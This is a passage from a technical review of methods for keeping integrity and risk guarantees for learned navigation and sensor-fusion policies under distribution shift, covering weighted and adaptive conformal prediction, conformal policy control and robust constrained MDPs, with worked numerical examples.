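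A designer could instead look for the highest probability of a large error within the set, but the radius would then have to be tiny. Moving a share of 10⁻⁷ of the probability by 5 m gives a distribution only 1.6 mm from the original, so any larger radius admits distributions that exceed the budget. For an error with a standard deviation of 1 m, estimating that standard deviation to within 1.6 mm takes about 200,000 independent samples, and the whole estimated distribution has to be that close to the true one.

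Jang and colleagues do not claim an integrity bound. Their optimality result applies to one linearised update at a time, and they tuned the radii for accuracy. The radii also depend on the units and scaling of the noise, so a value that works in one filter does not carry over to another.

### Reweighting old calibration data

If the designer knows exactly how the inputs have changed, old calibration data can still give a valid bound. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, give each calibration case a weight equal to the density ratio:

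w(x) = density of input x in the new conditions / density of x in the old conditions.

Ordinary split conformal prediction counts all the calibration scores equally. The weighted version gives calibration case i the share

pᵢ = w(xᵢ) / (Σⱼ w(xⱼ) + w(x)),

where x is the input of the new case. The new case's own share, w(x) divided by the same total, goes to an infinite score, because its error is still unknown. The bound is the smallest score at which the shares add up to at least 1 − α, where α is the permitted failure probability.

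Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal bounds on 1,503 noise measurements from wing sections, with a target coverage of 90%. They created a shift by resampling the test data with known weights, and repeated the experiment on 5,000 random splits. Ordinary conformal bounds covered 90.2% of cases on average without the shift but only 82.2% with it. Weighting raised average coverage under the shift to 90.8%.

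The method works only if the error has the same distribution as before for any given input. This condition holds when a vehicle simply spends more time in streets that the calibration set already covers, but fails when a new glass building makes strong signals unreliable. The calibration data must also include every kind of input that occurs in the new conditions, because no weighting can make data recorded without tunnels represent tunnels.

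The 2024 textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* describes a corresponding weighted method for label shift, in which the frequencies of the outcomes change but the distribution of inputs for each outcome stays the same. The weights again come from a likelihood ratio. In navigation, a known rise in the frequency of a fault would be label shift if the fault still affected the sensor readings in the same way. An engineer makes a similar correction in the protection-level equation by raising the prior probability of a fault hypothesis.

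#### The price in data

Weighting makes some cases count for much more than others, which leaves less information than the number of cases suggests. Tibshirani and colleagues use a common formula for the effective sample size:

n̂ = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ².

Suppose a calibration set has 10,000 cases, of which 100 come from bad conditions. The table shows what happens as bad conditions become more common in operation.

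| Share of bad conditions in operation | Weight of each bad case | Effective sample size | Smallest α that gives a finite bound in bad conditions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% (no shift) | 1 | 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 5% | 5 | 8,600 | 0.05% |
| 50% | 50 | 396 | 0.5% |
| 100% | 100 | 100 | 1% |

The last column follows from the share that goes to the infinite score. If this share exceeds α, the only valid bound is infinite. With half the operation in bad conditions and an α of 10⁻⁷, a finite bound would need about 500 million calibration cases. At one independent case per 100 seconds, collecting them would take nearly 1,600 years.

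The designer usually has to estimate the density ratio, and can do so with the classifier from the earlier drift test. If the classifier gives an input a probability p̂ of coming from the new conditions, the estimated weight is proportional to p̂ / (1 − p̂). In the wing-section test, two classifiers of this kind gave an average coverage of 91.0%, but the test had only five inputs, and one of the classifiers had exactly the right form for the artificial shift. The other sometimes assigned a probability of exactly 1, which makes the weight infinite, so Tibshirani and colleagues limited its output to between 0.01 and 0.99. *KMM-CP* (2026), which develops another way to estimate the weights, notes that the guarantee is exact only when the true ratio is known.

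### Correcting the bound from its own misses

Adaptive conformal inference does not need to know how the conditions have changed. It widens the bound after each miss and narrows it slowly while the bound holds. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, replace the fixed failure probability α with a working value αₜ and update it after every step:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + η(α − mₜ).

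Here mₜ is 1 if the error exceeded the bound and 0 otherwise, and η is the step size. With a target of 10% and their step size of 0.005, each miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045 and each success raises it by 0.0005, so nine successes cancel one miss. If αₜ falls below zero, the bound becomes infinite until enough successes have raised αₜ again.

They tested the method on stock market volatility. A fixed method's coverage fell far below the 90% target in some periods, including for Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, while the adaptive method's two-year average coverage stayed close to the target. They showed results for four of the twelve stocks, chosen because the fixed method clearly failed on them, and reported that the adaptive method performed well on all twelve.

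#### What the long-run guarantee says

After T steps, the share of misses satisfies:

|share of misses − α| ≤ (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + η) / (Tη).

This holds for any sequence of data, even one that an opponent chooses, because αₜ always stays between −η and 1 + η. The misses and successes therefore have to balance over time.

With a target of 10⁻⁷, a starting value of 10⁻⁷ and a step size of 0.01, the right-hand side is about 101/T. Reducing it to 10⁻⁷ takes about a billion steps, or 32 years at one per second. A single miss also lowers αₜ by 0.01, while each success raises it by only 10⁻⁹, so the bound would stay infinite for ten million steps and the system would be out of service for 116 days. A step size of 10⁻⁸ would avoid this, but bringing the right-hand side down to 10⁻⁷ would then take 10¹⁵ steps.

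The guarantee also does not cover any single moment. For example, a system that reported a protection level of zero every tenth second and an infinite one at all other times would miss exactly 10% of the time and so meet a 10% target, but none of its bounds would be useful.

At less demanding targets, the method can respond within an hour. In the earlier example, where sensor B's standard deviation rises to 1.5 m, errors exceed the 1% bound 8.3% of the time. With a step size of 0.005, the second miss comes after about 28 independent cases on average, or 47 minutes at one case per 100 seconds. By then αₜ has fallen to about 0.14%, but errors still exceed the bound 3% of the time. A third miss typically makes αₜ negative, and the bound is infinite for the next hour or so. Gibbs and Candès describe this trade-off, in which a larger step size adapts faster but makes the bound swing between too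 small and too large.

The method also needs prompt feedback on whether each bound held. With share prices, this feedback arrives the next day. A vehicle would need an accurate reference position to check the bound, and the bound cannot adapt where that reference is missing.

Later versions respond better to changing conditions but keep the same kind of guarantee. *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) gives bounds on coverage over shorter periods. It drops three unrealistic assumptions behind the original short-term result, including that the designer knows the size of the shift. However, its result applies to coverage only if the error distribution changes smoothly with the bound. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) adjusts earlier predictions as new data arrive, but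 again guarantees only the long-run share of misses.

Some papers define the requirement itself as a long-run average. Li (2025), in *A Risk-Aware Adaptive Robust MPC with Learned Uncertainty Quantification*, adjusts a controller's safety margin according to observed violations and tests the method on a simulated power converter. The paper's chance constraint limits the average violation probability as the number of steps goes to infinity. Any finite number of violations satisfies this limit because their share of an infinite run is zero, whereas an integrity requirement for a single landing approach does not allow an arbitrary number of violations.

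#### A run-time filter with an adaptive threshold

*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026) applies adaptive conformal inference to a run-time filter called ACoFi. A learned function predicts how safe each proposed action is, and the filter switches to a learned backup policy when the predicted safety is too low. Such filters usually switch at a fixed threshold, which becomes unreliable where the predictions are wrong.

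After each step, ACoFi compares the predicted safety with a value computed from the state that followed. It records how much the prediction overstated safety and adds a high quantile of these overstatements to the threshold for the next action. The adaptive update sets which quantile it uses. If recent predictions have overstated safety too often, the quantile becomes infinite and the backup takes over.

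In the first test, a simulated car steered past two obstacles using camera images, with 16 runs per setting. Huriot and colleagues trained the safety function with constant speed and exact steering, then added random disturbances. The table gives the average number of steps per run, out of about 600, on which the learned safety value was at or below the required margin.

| Conditions | No filter | Fixed threshold | ACoFi |
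| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As in training | 15.0 | 1.2 | 0.0 |
| Random speed | 15.2 | 3.8 | 2.0 |
| Random steering | 19.9 | 4.8 | 1.7 |
| Both disturbances | 17.8 | 3.4 | 2.4 |

The fixed filter had about three to four times as many violations under disturbances as in its training conditions. ACoFi had fewer violations than the fixed filter in every setting and used the backup on 22 to 26 steps per run, compared with 10 to 18. All the cars reached the goal five times.

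In a harder simulation with movable obstacles, the fixed filter averaged 140 violating steps per 1,000, while ACoFi averaged between 20 and 54, depending on its target. The car reached 5.9 goals per run without a filter but only about one with either filter.

The theory explains little of this success. With the first test's 20% target and a starting value of 20%, the guarantee limits the share of wrong safety estimates to about 23% over a 600-step run. Huriot and colleagues call the guarantee soft because it only limits the long-run rate of wrong safety estimates. It also concerns the learned safety value, which the filter uses as its own feedback and which is available at every step without an outside reference. A fusion system that used its own innovations this way would get no information about a bias it had already absorbed.

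### Staying close to a trusted policy

A new policy changes the distribution of the data, even on the same roads. This is the only kind of shift whose density ratio the designer can know exactly, because both policies are available as programs. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) uses this ratio to limit how far a new policy may depart from a trusted one.

Both policies must choose their actions at random. Let π₀(a | x) be the probability that the trusted policy chooses action a for input x, and π(a | x) the probability for the new one. The system uses a compromise:

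π_β(a | x) ∝ min(π(a | x), β π₀(a | x)).

A small β gives the trusted policy and a large β gives the new one. At intermediate values, the compromise policy follows the new policy except where that would make an action much more likely than it is under the trusted policy.

To choose β, the designer starts with the smallest value and works upwards. For each value, the designer reweights the recorded cases to represent the compromise policy and calculates the average loss, plus an allowance for the next case having the largest possible loss. The search stops when this total exceeds the risk limit α, and the system uses the last value that passed. If the loss is between 0 and B, the expected loss is then at most:

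α + max(α, B − α) ε.

The term ε measures the relative change in the chosen β when one calibration case is replaced by another. For a budget of 10⁻⁷ and a loss of 0 or 1, the second term is almost exactly ε, so the threshold would have to be stable to better than one part in ten million.

Prinster and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In the first, it selected training examples for regression models on three datasets, with a 20% limit on infeasible choices. The method kept to the limit, and in some cases the resulting models were more accurate than without it. In the second, a small language model designed sequences for a task that imitates a problem in protein engineering. Without control, the share of proposed sequences that were infeasible rose above 80%. Limits above 60% gave slightly better designs than no limit, probably because the model wasted fewer attempts. The third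 task was constrained Bayesian optimisation, in which a statistical model guides the search for the best solution. Here they compared the method with standard conservative optimisation.

None of these tasks involves navigation, and the limits in the first two are millions of times looser than an integrity budget. The theorem assumes exact weights, but in practice Prinster and colleagues approximate them because the exact ones take too long to compute.

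#### What this would require of a fusion policy

A conventional filter with a fixed weight cannot serve as the trusted policy. Its data cover only that weight, so the density ratio for any other weight is infinite. To collect usable data, the operator would have to vary the trusted filter's settings at random within a range already shown to be safe.

The guarantee also applies only to risk averaged over actions and conditions. In the two-sensor example, suppose the trusted policy uses a weight of 0.165 on sensor A except on one occasion in 10,000, when it uses 0.8, and the new policy uses 0.8 on 99% of occasions. Even if the risks were known exactly, the method would choose a β of about 0.09, and the compromise policy would use 0.8 on about one occasion in 1,100. As with the earlier mixture of these two weights, only the average risk would be within the budget.

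If settings affect later estimates, a whole approach has to count as one case, and the ratios for its steps multiply. If a new policy makes each chosen setting only 1.1 times as likely as before, the ratio reaches 1.6 million after 150 steps. A handful of recorded approaches would then hold nearly all the weight in the data.

Finally, the input distribution must stay the same. Prinster and colleagues say that if it shifts, the designer may have to recalibrate or accept some loss of risk control. The method covers a retrained policy in the same city, but not a move to a new city.

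### The worst case over ways the world may behave

Robust constrained Markov decision processes bring an ambiguity set into training. An ordinary CMDP has one transition model, which gives the probability of each next state after an action. The robust version has a set 𝒫 of such models and solves:

maximise min V(π, P) subject to max J(π, P) ≤ d.

V is the expected total reward of policy π under transition model P, J is its expected total cost, and d is the limit on that cost. The minimum and the maximum are each taken over all models in 𝒫. *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2025) traces the approach to earlier work that trained policies on the worst plausible dynamics but did not constrain a separate cost.

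The worst-case model for the reward may differ from the worst-case model for the cost. When they differ, no single set of visit frequencies describes both, so the usual proof that CMDPs have a zero duality gap no longer applies. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) therefore proposes a method that does not rely on a zero gap.

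The performance lost by guarding against the worst case depends on the size of the set of possible conditions. For a single decision in the two-sensor example, if B's standard deviation may be anywhere from 1.0 to 1.1 m, the best permitted weight on A falls from 0.27 to 0.237. The fused estimate's standard deviation in the original conditions rises by only 4%, from 0.74 to 0.77 m. If B's standard deviation may reach 1.5 m, no weight meets the risk budget. Even the best one, about 0.31, has a risk of 5.2 × 10⁻⁶, so without a monitor the only permitted policy is to withdraw.

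Another approach keeps the ordinary policy and calculates how much a bounded shift can harm it. *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the bound:

P(violation) ≤ α + Lδ.

Here α is the violation probability before the shift, δ is the size of the shift, and L is the largest rate at which the risk can grow with δ. The bound is valid but loose for small probabilities, because tail risk grows slowly at first and then steeply. At a weight of 0.27, covering shifts in B's standard deviation up to 1.5 m requires an L of about 9 × 10⁻⁵ per metre. For a rise to 1.1 m, the formula gives 9 × 10⁻⁶, nearly forty times the actual risk of 2.4 × 10⁻⁷.

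Both approaches need a trustworthy set or shift size. Ganguly, Pandit and Ghosh (2026), in *Optimistic Policy Learning under Pessimistic Adversaries with Regret and Violation Guarantees*, criticise existing robust methods for making strong assumptions about how far reality can be from a known model. They treat the outside influence as an opponent with its own policy, which would suit an attacker who adjusts false satellite signals in response to the receiver. They guarantee that total violations grow more slowly than the number of learning rounds, so the average per round tends to zero, although the total may keep growing.

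#### Measured violations after a shift

Few studies count how often a policy violates its safety constraint after conditions shift. A literature search in October 2026 found such counts only in the work of Huriot and colleagues, where violations by the fixed-threshold filter rose from 1.2 per run to between 3.4 and 4.8.

Results for robust CMDPs mostly concern training. *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust CMDP* (2025) compares its method with two earlier ones on a standard test problem. The earlier methods violated the worst-case constraint for nearly 500 training iterations before meeting it. The new method stayed just inside the limit throughout and converged in about 50 iterations. This difference matters for a policy that learns on a real vehicle, but the comparison does not test what happens when conditions fall outside the chosen uncertainty set.

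*RobustRLlib* (2026), a benchmark for robust reinforcement learning, applies each shift independently of the learning method and keeps the cost limit in place during the shift. Researchers can therefore use it to measure robustness and safety together, and it may make such measurements more common.

### Choosing a method

The choice depends on what the operator knows about the change.

| The change | Method | What remains of the guarantee | Main limit |
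| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known: the mix of conditions has changed by a known ratio | Reweight the calibration set | The same average failure probability | Errors must depend on the inputs as before, and small probabilities need too much data |
| Known: only the policy has changed | Limit its departure from a trusted policy | An average risk near the limit | Inputs must have the same distribution, and the trusted policy must have tried the new settings |
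| Bounded: the change stays within a stated set | Optimise for the worst case in the set | The full bound for every member of the set, if the constraint limits the risk itself | Nothing outside the set, and a large set may leave no permitted setting |
| Slow drift, with true positions available soon afterwards | Adaptive conformal inference | The long-run share of misses | Nothing about a single moment, and practical only for targets of about 1% or more |
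| Unknown | Reduce the policy's authority or stop | None for the policy's own output | The system must notice the change |

Only the method in the worst-case row can support a budget of 10⁻⁷, and only with an argument that the change cannot be larger than the set allows. Manufacturers can often make this argument for a sensor's temperature range, but it is much harder to make for the reflections in an unfamiliar city.

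When the change is unknown, reducing the policy's authority means returning to settings that rely less on what the policy has learned, but even this can fail. The next table compares 0.27, the best weight in the two-sensor example, with 0.165, the weight with the lowest risk in the original conditions.

| Change | Risk at a weight of 0.27 | Risk at a weight of 0.165 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 9.7 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.8 × 10⁻⁹ |
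| A's fault probability rises to 10⁻³ | 9.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| B's standard deviation rises to 1.1 m | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 7.3 × 10⁻⁸ |
| B develops 10 m faults with probability 10⁻⁶ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |
| B's standard deviation rises to 1.5 m | 7.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.8 × 10⁻⁵ |

Moving to 0.165 brings the risk back within budget after the first two changes but hardly helps after the third. After the last change, it makes the risk nine times higher, because the supposedly cautious setting relies more on the sensor that has become worse. An operator who doesn't know which change has occurred cannot tell whether moving to 0.165 is safe.

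Ceasing to use the position estimate is sound in all of these cases as far as the estimate itself is concerned, but it reduces continuity, and the vehicle still needs a way to stop or continue safely without the estimate. This method also depends on an alarm, which a slow bias common to both sensors may never trigger.
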